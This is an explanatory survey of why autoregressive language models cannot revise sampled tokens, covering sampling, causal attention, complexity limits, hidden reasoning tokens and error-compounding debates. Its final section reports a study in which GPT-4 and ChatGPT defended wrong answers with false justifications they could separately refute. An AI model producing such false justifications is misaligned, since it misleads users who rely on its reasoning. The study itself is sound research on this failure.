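# Why autoregressive generation cannot revise sampled tokens, and how reasoning traces that list alternatives work around it

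## How a language model generates text one token at a time

Most large language models generate text autoregressively, which means one token at a time, with each token depending on the text before it. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the end. It then repeats the process with the longer text. No step deletes or replaces a token added earlier.

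This matters most for problems that take many steps. If a language model samples a wrong digit while solving an equation, it can't cross the digit out as a person could on paper, so the digit stays in its input for the rest of the solution. Current models still correct many of their own mistakes, but they do so by appending new tokens.

### One turn of the loop

Each step starts from the prefix, which is the user's prompt plus all the tokens generated so far. Krishnamurthy (2026) gives equations for the whole procedure in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* and notes that once generation starts, the prompt has no special status beyond being the first part of the sequence. The network (in nearly all current systems a transformer, described below) turns the prefix into a list of scores, one for every token in its vocabulary. A token can be just a fragment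 of a word, and Krishnamurthy puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens.

The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a positive number that the user or the provider chooses. Suppose the prefix ends in "17 × 6 =" and, to keep the sums small, that the vocabulary holds only the tokens 102, 112 and 96. Give them the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The temperature then has this effect:

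| Temperature | 102 | 112 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

A low temperature τ concentrates probability on the most likely token, and as τ approaches zero the choice becomes deterministic, which is called greedy decoding. Raising the temperature makes the tokens' probabilities more equal.

The next step is to sample a token. At temperature 1, this toy model writes 112 about one time in four, although it gives the correct 102 the highest score. The text can therefore be wrong even when the network ranks the correct token first. Greedy decoding would prevent this error, but not errors where the network gives a wrong token the top score.

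Finally, the program appends the token to the prefix and runs the network again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, explains that the program stops when the model draws a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length. Krishnamurthy reprints the sampling code of nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source model implementation. The only line in that code that changes the sequence appends the new token to its end.

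The loop follows an identity from probability theory, the chain rule. The probability of a text of n tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each turn of the loop computes one factor and samples a token from it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with letters. Given a start symbol and "a", the model picks "b", then picks "c" given "a b", then "d" given "a b c". The identity holds for every probability distribution over texts, so writing from left to right does not by itself rule out any text. But the loop samples from each factor before it computes the next one, and it never samples from an earlier factor again. Once it has drawn 112, it can only continue from "17 × 6 = 112", even though 102 had a probability of 0.66 in the factor that produced 112.

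### What "cannot revise" means

Saying that a language model cannot revise its output can mean that the sampled token stays, that the internal states behind it stay, or that the rejected candidates are gone. These three facts have different causes and consequences.

The generation loop keeps each sampled token in the model's input. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, call this "causal commitment" and regard it as the defining property of autoregressive generation. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, describes the process as a machine with seven separate stores, including the token history, the network's temporary working values, the scores, and the text on the screen. The commitment is in the token history. Later turns take their input from there and not from the screen, so an interface that hides or tidies a passage does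 not change what the model receives. Tokens leave the input only when the text exceeds the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once (Krishnamurthy gives about 100,000 as typical). The oldest tokens are then dropped, whether or not they are wrong.

The internal states stay for a different reason, which lies in the architecture. A transformer consists of layers, and each layer computes a vector for every position in the prefix. The step that moves information between positions is attention. From each position's vector the layer derives a query, a key and a value, which are again vectors. To update position t, it takes the dot product of t's query with the key of each position i, scales the results, passes them through a softmax to get weights that sum to one, and forms the average of the values with those weights:

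output at t = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, with aₜᵢ = softmax over i of (qₜ · kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. In causal attention the sum covers only position t and the positions before it. A mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reason: during generation the later tokens do not exist yet, and the mask imposes the same condition in training, so that the network learns to predict each token from what stands to its left.

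It follows, layer by layer, that the states at position 40 depend only on tokens 1 to 40, so later tokens cannot change them. Inference software can therefore store the keys and values of all past positions in a key-value cache. At each step, it processes only the new token, adds its key and value to the cache, and compares its query with the cached keys. For a prefix of T tokens, this reduces the work per new token from the order of T² operations to the order of T, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*. The cache saves computation but is not what prevents revision, since recomputing every state from the same prefix without it would give the same result at position 40, apart from rounding.

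If the model writes an incorrect 112 at position 40, the states at that position are computed without any information from later tokens. A later "no, that is wrong" adds states at its own positions but leaves the states at position 40 unchanged. Every position after that can attend to both the error and its rejection.

The candidates that were not sampled leave even less of a record. The text shows 112 but not that 102 had the highest score, and the scores themselves are not kept. In Krishnamurthy's equations, the scores come from the output of the last layer, while the cached keys and values come from the inputs to each layer, so no later position can look up the scores. The cache does hold the intermediate results that led to the scores, and a later position might reconstruct part of the lost information from them.

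Some evidence suggests that the information needed for such a reconstruction exists. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied algebra problems that a small Llama model (3 billion parameters) answered inconsistently. At each token of a solution, they resampled the rest many times and recorded how often each final answer came up. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple read-out of the model's internal state, to predict this spread of answers from the state at that one token. Its error was 0.11, where zero is perfect. A probe fitted to another model that processed the same text had an error of 0.19, and assigning all the probability to the most common answer gave 0.85. Most of the information about where a solution might go was therefore already in the text, and the model's own states seem to have added a little more. It is hard to say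 how much more from ten problems, especially since the comparison model was smaller and may simply have been worse at extracting the information from the text.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for traces of an unused solution. They trained small transformers to find a path through a graph that contained two correct routes and a decoy. When a model solved the task, its states before it wrote anything carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it did not take as about the decoy. For longer routes, the ratio fell to 1.45. This shows that the states distinguish a route that reaches the goal from one that does not, but not that the network weighed both routes or that later positions use the information. *Before the Choice* (2026) raises this problem for the whole line of work, because a state may reveal a valid alternative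 merely by encoding the task relations that imply it.

An intervention can better show whether later positions can read anything from the stored states, or cache, that the text lacks. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model over a fixed opening exchange while adding a vector representing a concept, such as love or programming, to its middle layers. They then removed the vector, which left the text unchanged but the cache altered, and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document on how information can travel through the cache, the probability of "yes" was 39.9%, compared with 0.8% for an unaltered cache. Without the document, altering the cache raised the probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. In a larger Llama model, the same document made detection worse.

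Later positions can therefore pick up information that no token records, but not reliably. An artificial vector is probably also a stronger signal than a candidate token that was almost sampled. A model that will need an alternative later is better off having it in the text.

### What the loop leaves open

A model can contradict what it has already written. Every continuation has some probability, and after the incorrect "17 × 6 = 112", a well-trained model may give a high probability to "wait, that is not right". In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of a range of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them within the same response. Some corrections were explicit, while in others the model continued with the right value without mentioning the error.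 Models without special training for long reasoning also made these corrections.

A program outside the network has even more freedom because it can edit the prefix as a list. It can cut the text at any token, drop the cache entries after the cut and sample again. Zur and colleagues resample this way. In one of their problems, a book that cost 25.00 sells for 25.75, a profit of 3%. The model's solution reached the words "we can calculate the loss", and at the token "loss" the probable final answer changed from a 3% profit to a 3% loss. When the program cut the text before that token and sampled again, the model could still readily reach the correct answer.

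The network's parameters were the same on both sides of the cut. The prefix differed by one token, and the loop had no step that could remove it. In this sense the limit comes from the generation loop rather than the network's knowledge, and a different loop can lift it. In Wang and colleagues' method, for instance, a program erases a stretch of text where the model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold and resamples it from the same prefix. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) changes the sampling procedure so that it can replace recent tokens.

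Wang and colleagues also make the much stronger claim that, in the ordinary loop, early disturbances inevitably cause a long solution to collapse. Their own results are evidence against this. The researchers count every draw that departs from the top-scoring token as a disturbance, and long sampled solutions probably contain many of those. Yet an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained with a standard method and ran without erasing still solved problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, in 52% of attempts.

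### The reasoning trace and the final answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long working text, the reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. The same loop generates the trace and then the answer, token by token, in one sequence. According to Boman, the model cannot erase the trace, because its tokens join the token history like all others, and the final answer is conditional on them.

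In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common training method for reasoning models, a program checks only the final output and not the reasoning trace, for example by comparing a number with the known solution. Krishnamurthy suggests that this encourages self-correction to emerge. It may do so because a trace that contains a mistake and a successful repair earns the same reward as a flawless one. The model cannot remove a wrong token from the trace, but the token need not reduce the reward if the model corrects the mistake before the answer begins.

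Users may see little of this. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), a study of models that follow paths in images, counted self-corrections in reasoning traces, but for Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash it had to count them in summaries, because those models do not expose the full trace. A clean final answer can then look like the product of deletion when the model has in fact written a correction. In the running example, with 5 still to add, the difference looks like this:

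> Deletion: 17 × 6 = 102, so the total is 107.
>
> Correction: 17 × 6 = 112. No, 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, which makes 102, so the total is 107.

Unlike deletion, which would remove any effect of 112 on later tokens, correction leaves 112 in the prefix, so everything that follows depends on a text that contains both numbers. The correction also takes many extra tokens. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to write in roughly this form, with separate types of step for ordinary working, flagging an error and giving the repaired version. A model can use the same method to try several candidates in turn in its reasoning trace. But no rule in the loop makes the later tokens build on 102 and ignore 112. Whether they do depends on how much weight the network has learned to give to the correction.

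## What is lost when output must be produced in a fixed order

Committing to one token at a time loses nothing if every next-token probability is exact and the sampler draws tokens according to those probabilities. By the chain rule, each text is then generated with the correct probability. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, therefore call writing token by token statistically equivalent to generating a whole document at once.

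Generating text one token at a time in a fixed order causes two problems even before the model makes a mistake. Users often want the likeliest text, or text that meets some condition, and choosing tokens one by one is a poor way to get either. For some kinds of text, the exact next-token probabilities are also too hard to compute in the order the text must appear.

### Greedy choice and the likeliest text

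Suppose a text can begin with A, which has probability 0.6, or with B, which has probability 0.4. Three continuations can follow A, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Two can follow B, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The most likely text that begins with A has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the most likely text that begins with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding picks A because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and it can then no longer produce the most likely text, which begins with B.

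Sampling at temperature 1 writes the likeliest text 36% of the time, as it should. Lower temperatures introduce some of the greedy error. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, and it matters whether this is done to each token or to whole texts:

| Text | Temperature 1 | 0.5, token by token | 0.5, whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, best continuation | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
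| A, either of the other two | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| B, best continuation | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| B, other continuation | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |

In this example, lowering the temperature makes the model produce the most likely text less often, although it is meant to favor likely texts. Temperature is applied to each token separately, so lowering it strengthens the preference for A regardless of what can follow.

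A program could list all five texts in this example and pick the best. But the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that finding the most likely one is NP-hard. An efficient method for finding it could also be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

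The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula that make the formula true. For a formula with m variables, the proof defines a model that first writes m random bits, one value for each variable. If these values make the formula true, the text ends there. If not, the model adds one of two filler tokens, each with probability one half, and then stops. With three variables, each text that satisfies the formula has probability 1/8 and each other text has probability 1/16. The most likely text therefore gives a solution whenever one exists. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, since it takes at most one check of the formula, but finding the most likely text means solving the formula.

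A language model's next token can depend on the entire prefix, so a program searching for the best text has no general way to discard prefixes safely. In a simple Markov model, the next token depends only on a state with a limited number of values, so the program can keep the best text leading to each state and discard the rest.

This is a worst-case result about a broad class of models, and the proof uses an artificial model. It doesn't show that the most likely answer to an ordinary prompt is hard to find, but it explains why practical systems use approximations such as beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones.

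### Conditions that the whole text must meet

A similar problem arises when a text must satisfy a condition that depends on tokens not yet written, such as a rhyme or an exact length. If E is the condition, the correct probability for the next token a is

p(a | prefix, E) = p(a | prefix) × P(E | prefix, a) / P(E | prefix)

The model supplies the first factor. The second, P(E | prefix, a), is the probability that a text continuing with a will meet the condition, and it depends on all possible continuations.

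Suppose the text in the example above must end in a word that is the most likely continuation of B and one of the two less likely continuations of A. The qualifying text that begins with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the one that begins with A has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so a correct sampler should begin with A one time in three. A program that samples the first token from the model as usual and forces only the last word will begin with A 60% of the time. Every text it produces meets the condition, but the proportions are wrong because it samples the first token without regard to the ending.

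To correct the first token, the program needs the probability of the required ending after each possible start. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* gives the example of a text that must end in "love".<br>

Computing that probability means adding up the probabilities of every text with this ending. According to the 2025 paper, the number of such texts is roughly the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the text's length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 free positions before the last word, that is about 10⁹⁴ texts.

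Pachet and Roy prove that a general shortcut is unlikely. They reuse the satisfiability model and ask for the probability that a text ends right after the m variable values, which happens exactly when the values satisfy the formula. That probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, so anyone who can compute it exactly can count the solutions. This makes the task #P-hard. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. The task is this hard even when the only condition is that the text has a certain length.

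A fixed beginning is still easy to handle, because the program can put it in the prefix and let the model continue. A fixed ending is hard in general, and so is filling a gap in the middle of a text, because the model has to choose words that lead into text that is already fixed. Pachet and Roy suggest that this is why language models often miss a required syllable count by one or offer a near rhyme.

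A simple way to sample exactly is to generate complete texts and discard them until one meets the condition, but this is slow when few texts qualify. If one in a million does, it takes a million attempts on average.

### The factoring argument

In the cases so far, each next-token probability was easy to compute, and the difficulty lay in what the user wanted from the whole text. In other cases, the next-token probabilities themselves are hard to compute. Gabriel Wu described a simple example in a May 2023 blog post, and *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) builds on it.

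The task is to write two random primes and their product. In the order "89, 97, 8633" this is easy. The model picks a prime and writes it, does the same again, and then computes the product from the two numbers in its prefix. Now suppose the product has to come first, as in "8633, 89, 97". An ordinary program has no trouble with this order either. It picks the primes, holds them in memory, prints the product and then prints the primes. An autoregressive model has no such memory, and for large primes the following argument shows that it must fail:

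1. Suppose an efficient model could write the product N and then its factors, with the correct probabilities.
2. Once N is in the prefix, the model has only the prefix to go on. It makes no difference whether the model wrote N or someone else put it there.
3. A user could therefore enter a product whose factors are unknown and let the model continue. Only the two prime factors can correctly follow N, so the model would write them.
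4. The model would then be an efficient method for factoring large numbers. No such method is known for ordinary computers, and widely used cryptography depends on there being none.

The key-value cache doesn't change the second step. Its contents depend only on the prefix, so it can't hold a pair of primes that was chosen but not written out.

Cao and Vempala assume that no efficient algorithm can factor more than 1% of products of two large random primes. They show that, for long enough numbers, a model's output distribution on this task must then differ from the correct one by at least 0.99, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. This holds for any efficient model, so further training can't remove the gap.

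The same paper also proves that minimizing next-token loss can produce a recurrent network whose next k tokens no test of limited size can reliably distinguish from real text. This doesn't contradict the factoring result, because the theorem allows the network's running time to grow exponentially with k.

The same problem arises in Twenty Questions, where a player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A model that answers without first writing down an object must work out, for each question, how likely "yes" is among all the objects that fit its earlier answers. This is manageable for "Is it alive?" but becomes intractable if there are many possible objects and the questions are about, say, single digits of a cryptographic code computed from the object's name.

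These examples matter when the output has to be random and varied. A model asked for just one product and its factors could memorize "8633, 89, 97" and give that every time. It is harder to produce fresh examples with the right probabilities, as a puzzle setter does by starting from a solution and then hiding it.

### A stronger assumption and an earlier result

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) reached a related conclusion earlier, but it assumes that the model can efficiently compute the probability of each next token. Wu's argument assumes only that the model can efficiently sample the next token, so it also covers samplers that cannot compute their own probabilities. Both results apply to standard language models, because the softmax gives a probability for every token.

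Lin and colleagues consider texts that consist of a logical formula followed by values that satisfy it. Checking such a text is easy. But after the formula, the model must give the first value a positive probability of being "true" only if some solution begins that way, and deciding this is NP-hard. They conclude that no efficient autoregressive model can assign positive probability to all the correct texts and no others. Nor can such a model approximate all the nonzero next-token probabilities to within any constant factor. A model that stored the answers could avoid these limits, but its size would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. These results assume a standard conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

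In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) measure the loss in bits, under the same requirement that probabilities be efficient to compute. They prove that a good next-token model is equivalent, to within 2 bits, to a good compression method whose compressed texts sort in the same alphabetical order as the originals. Compression without this restriction can do far better on some texts if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate.

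A pseudorandom generator shows how the order of a text can affect the number of bits a next-token model needs to encode it. The generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from random bits. Suppose a 100-bit seed yields 1,000 bits, and the text consists of the long string followed by the seed. A compressor can store just the seed, which takes 100 bits. A next-token model must predict the long string first. Each bit of the string looks like a fair coin toss and takes about one bit to encode, so the model needs about 1,000 bits before it reaches the seed. If the seed came first, the model would need 100 bits for it and could then compute the rest.

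### What a small memory or a free order would add

Arnon and colleagues ask more generally which texts an efficient left-to-right sampler can produce. At each step, their sampler can read the whole prefix and use fresh randomness, but it carries nothing else over from earlier steps. They limit the computation per step but not the sampler's architecture or training.

The answer depends on how much more random the next token looks than it is. Entropy measures the actual uncertainty about the next token given the prefix, and pseudoentropy measures how uncertain that token appears to any efficient test. Arnon and colleagues add up the difference between pseudoentropy and entropy over all positions and prove that an efficient memoryless sampler can closely match a distribution if and only if this total is small. The proof builds on 2012 work by Vadhan and Zheng. In the factoring example, the total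 is large because the product determines the factors, yet their digits look largely random to any efficient test.

The paper then considers a sampler with k bits of private memory and shows how to replace that memory with extra computation. At each step, the memoryless version reruns the earlier steps many times, keeps the runs that agree with the visible text, and uses them to estimate what the memory would contain. This multiplies the amount of computation by roughly 2ᵏ. For ten bits the factor is about a thousand, so extra computation can largely replace a very small memory. In Twenty Questions, a choice among a million objects takes 20 bits, and a computer can go through the whole list at each question. For a hundred bits the factor would be about 10³⁰, and storing two large primes takes far more than a hundred bits.

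It is not known whether 2ᵏ is necessary. Arnon and colleagues prove that any method that estimates the memory's contents only from independent samples needs on the order of 2ᵏ samples, but they note that this doesn't rule out a smaller circuit that works in some other way.

A sampler can also avoid the problem without private memory if it can insert tokens anywhere in the text. It writes the two primes first and then inserts the product before them. For any one-way function f, it can likewise produce the text "f(x), x" by writing x and then inserting f(x) before it, which reproduces the distribution exactly. For a left-to-right sampler, the mismatch must exceed log₂ n bits, where n is the length of x. If it were smaller, starting the sampler from f(x) would produce a valid x at least once in n attempts, which is too often for a one-way function.

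Writing from right to left would also work for these two examples, but insertion can do more than any fixed order. No efficient memoryless sampler with a fixed order can faithfully produce the output of a pseudorandom generator. Arnon and colleagues construct a generator for which insertion succeeds. Their sampler writes random bits that encode a seed, uses the seed to produce the long string, and then inserts more random bits among the first ones until the seed can no longer be read from them. Under a stronger cryptographic assumption, however, there are texts that an ordinary program can generate efficiently but an insertion sampler can't.

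### Hidden tokens as private memory

Wu's simplest remedy keeps the ordinary loop and lets the model write tokens that the user doesn't see. The model writes "89, 97" in the hidden part, then "8633, 89, 97" in the visible part. Because the hidden tokens are in the prefix, the model only has to multiply the two numbers and copy them. In Twenty Questions, it can write down an object before the first question and consult it before each answer. This works only while the hidden tokens stay in the prefix, so if the program removes them between turns, the model no longer has a chosen object.

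A reasoning trace can serve this purpose whether or not the user sees it, as long as the working comes before the answer. Lin and colleagues prove that this order is necessary. If hidden tokens come before the visible text, a model can write a solution first and then a formula that the solution satisfies, so it can produce all satisfiable formulas and no others. Hidden tokens after the visible text don't help, because the visible tokens have already been sampled without them.

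The price is that the probability of a visible text becomes hard to compute. If x is the visible text and z the hidden one, then

p(x) = Σ_z p(z, x)

where the sum covers every hidden text that could have come before x. Sampling is still easy, because the model writes one z and then one x. But a program that wants to know how probable a particular answer was may have to add up exponentially many terms.

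Hidden tokens remove the limits imposed by the order of the visible text and the lack of private memory. With enough hidden tokens, a model can write down the random choices and intermediate results of any efficient program, then copy out the result in whatever order the task requires.

Reasoning traces don't make hard problems easy. If a user supplies a large N and asks for its factors, the model didn't choose the primes, so it can't write them down in advance and has to search for them. Trying possible divisors of a 100-digit number one by one could take up to 10⁵⁰ steps. Finding the most likely text also remains NP-hard. If the whole text must meet a condition, the model can write drafts in its trace and reject those that fail. But a condition that few texts meet still requires many drafts, and every rejected draft takes up space in the context window.

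Hidden tokens also cannot be changed once sampled. If the model mistakenly writes 91 (7 × 13) in its trace as one of the two primes and never corrects the error later, it will multiply 91 by 97 and present 8827 as a product of two primes.

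## How one wrong token affects the tokens after it

A wrong token stays in the prefix, but how much harm it does depends on what the model writes next. The model may correct the error a line later, or it may build on it and make new mistakes. Yann LeCun, a neural network researcher, has argued that the accumulation of such errors dooms long autoregressive texts.

### LeCun's formula

On a lecture slide, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

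P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of error at each token is e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 500-token answer 0.7% of the time. With e = 0.001, a 500-token answer is correct 61% of the time, but a 5,000-token answer only 0.7%. To produce an error-free 10,000-token trace half the time, the model could make only about one error per 14,000 tokens. The slide calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

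The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that the chance of an error at each token is the same whatever came before, and that the model never recovers from an error. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from 2024, LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption". When Fridman asks whether the truth in the training data might lead the model back to correct text, LeCun replies that training can cover perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but not the long tail of unusual ones. This is a reason to expect that e stays above zero, but it doesn't show that a model can't recover.

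The effect of a wrong token depends on what counts as correct. If every token has to be right, as in a program that must run exactly as written, one wrong token can spoil the whole text. In a reasoning trace, only the final answer has to be right, and the model can reject an error as long as it has room to continue. A wrong token in the trace can therefore make a correct answer less likely, but it doesn't rule one out, because some continuation still ends correctly.

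Wang and colleagues make the related argument that small gaps in log-probability add up from token to token, so the probability of the whole text is distorted exponentially. This is true, but it concerns the exact wording. If a model gives each token 99% of the probability it should have, a 500-token text gets only about 0.7% of its proper probability. Yet the model might differ from a perfect one only in preferring "so" to "therefore", and everything it writes could still be correct.

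*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong et al., 2025) cites an objection that the writer Gwern raised in 2023 to LeCun's formula, in which the probability of error can only rise as the text grows. Gwern argued that it can also fall, because models that reason in writing sometimes correct themselves partway through.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra of LeCun's argument but asks whether its assumptions describe real systems. He proposes measuring how success varies with length and checking whether LeCun's formula or a model with recovery fits better. He focuses mainly on systems with a verifier, which is anything that judges whether a candidate is right, such as a program that checks proofs. If recovery fits better, he argues, the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a verifier, rather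 than between autoregressive models and other kinds. The post gives no results for this test.

LeCun's more recent criticism has a different emphasis. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he lists three limitations of language models, and the formula is not among them. He says that a "pure LLM" does no search, and that a system is no longer pure if it generates many candidates and uses a second network to pick the best. *AI for the Real World*, in the newsletter anneliesgamble, quotes him as calling chain-of-thought (writing out steps before an answer) "very, very inefficient". The claim that reasoning in text is inefficient is much weaker than the claim that long texts are bound to go wrong.

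### What changes if the model can recover

Suppose that at each token the text is either on track or off it. While it is on track, the next token takes it off with probability e. While it is off track, the next token brings it back with probability r. If qₜ is the probability of being on track after t tokens, then

qₜ₊₁ = (1 − e) qₜ + r (1 − qₜ)

The probability stops changing when losses and gains balance, which means e × q = r × (1 − q). Solving for q gives the long-run share of time on track:

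q = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this is 0.1/0.11, or 91%. The model stays on track for 100 tokens on average, then goes off track for 10. Starting from a correct prefix, the full solution is

qₜ = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ᵗ

Setting r to zero gives (1 − e)ᵗ, which is LeCun's formula. With e fixed at 0.01, the result depends on r as follows:

| Recovery chance r | Average tokens until recovery | On track at token 500 | On track in the long run |
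|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 91% | 91% |

The dispute is therefore about the size of r compared with e. Even with r = 0.1, only 0.7% of texts reach token 500 without ever going off track, so LeCun's number still holds for texts in which every token counts. But in a reasoning trace, the model only has to be on track when it writes the answer.

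Recovering from most errors is not enough to keep a text of unlimited length on track. Suppose that r is 0.1 for 99 errors in 100, but the model never recovers from the remaining one. The probability of being on track then decays exponentially again, though much more slowly, and half of all traces are permanently off track after about 7,600 tokens. A later section covers how often reasoning models recover in practice.

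The two-state model also keeps e and r constant. If an error makes another error more likely or recovery less likely, the real figures will be worse than those in the table.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In standard training, a model learns to predict each token from a prefix of real text. When it generates, the prefix contains its own tokens, including its mistakes, and may look unlike anything in the training data, so one mistake may lead to others. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) bounds the total error. If the average error per step is ε on prefixes of real text, the total over T steps lies between εT, when errors don't accumulate, and a worst case that grows with εT². For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT is 0.1 and εT² is 10.

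Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested where current models fall between such extremes. They begin with LeCun's assumptions but draw a more hopeful conclusion from them. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of H steps succeeds with probability pᴴ. The length at which the success rate falls to s is therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete a 69-step task half the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends this to 693 steps, ten times as many.

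To test whether p stays constant, Sinha and colleagues used a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a list of many five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If they name first "table" (34) and then "river" (−12), the correct totals are 34 and 22.

Five of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first step when they answered without any working. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If accuracy were constant, a 50% success rate at turn 15 would mean about 95.5% accuracy per step, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first step. To measure the decline directly, the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total,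 even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell from turn to turn, so the models were making new mistakes, not just carrying old ones forward.

The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

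Larger models coped better with length. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy also dropped as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this drop is a side effect of language models' useful ability to pick up patterns from examples in their prompts, since a history full of wrong sums is also a pattern. On this account, the model goes wrong because it continues the prefix too closely, not because the prefix is unfamiliar, as in exposure bias.

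For Qwen3 models trained to write a reasoning trace, accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not have this effect, and asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task rather than a likely continuation of the text. Another is that the software removes the traces of earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The traces didn't refer back to earlier answers, and removing the history also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models.

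This limits what the experiment can show about errors within a trace. The planted errors were in answers from earlier turns, and a model can ignore those answers if it recalculates the total from the words. An error in the trace the model is still writing is harder to ignore, because the next steps may depend on it.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out any working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among 2025 reasoning models, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under LeCun's assumptions, GPT-5's result would mean one error in about 9,750 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's one in about 540. Newer models have since replaced all four. The task is also easier than many real ones because a model can add the numbers in any order, while the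 steps of a proof often depend on one another.

### Defending a wrong answer

In a conversation, a wrong first token can cause the other errors in an answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. A third asked whether a number is prime, and the rest asked either whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college or whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, committing to an answer before working it out. GPT-4 answered only 17% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 40%.

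The models always followed a wrong answer with a justification. GPT-4 stated that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said no. In such separate checks, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often had the relevant knowledge but wrote something false to stay consistent with their first token. The rates may be somewhat too high, because the right answer to a check on a false claim is "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would do well.

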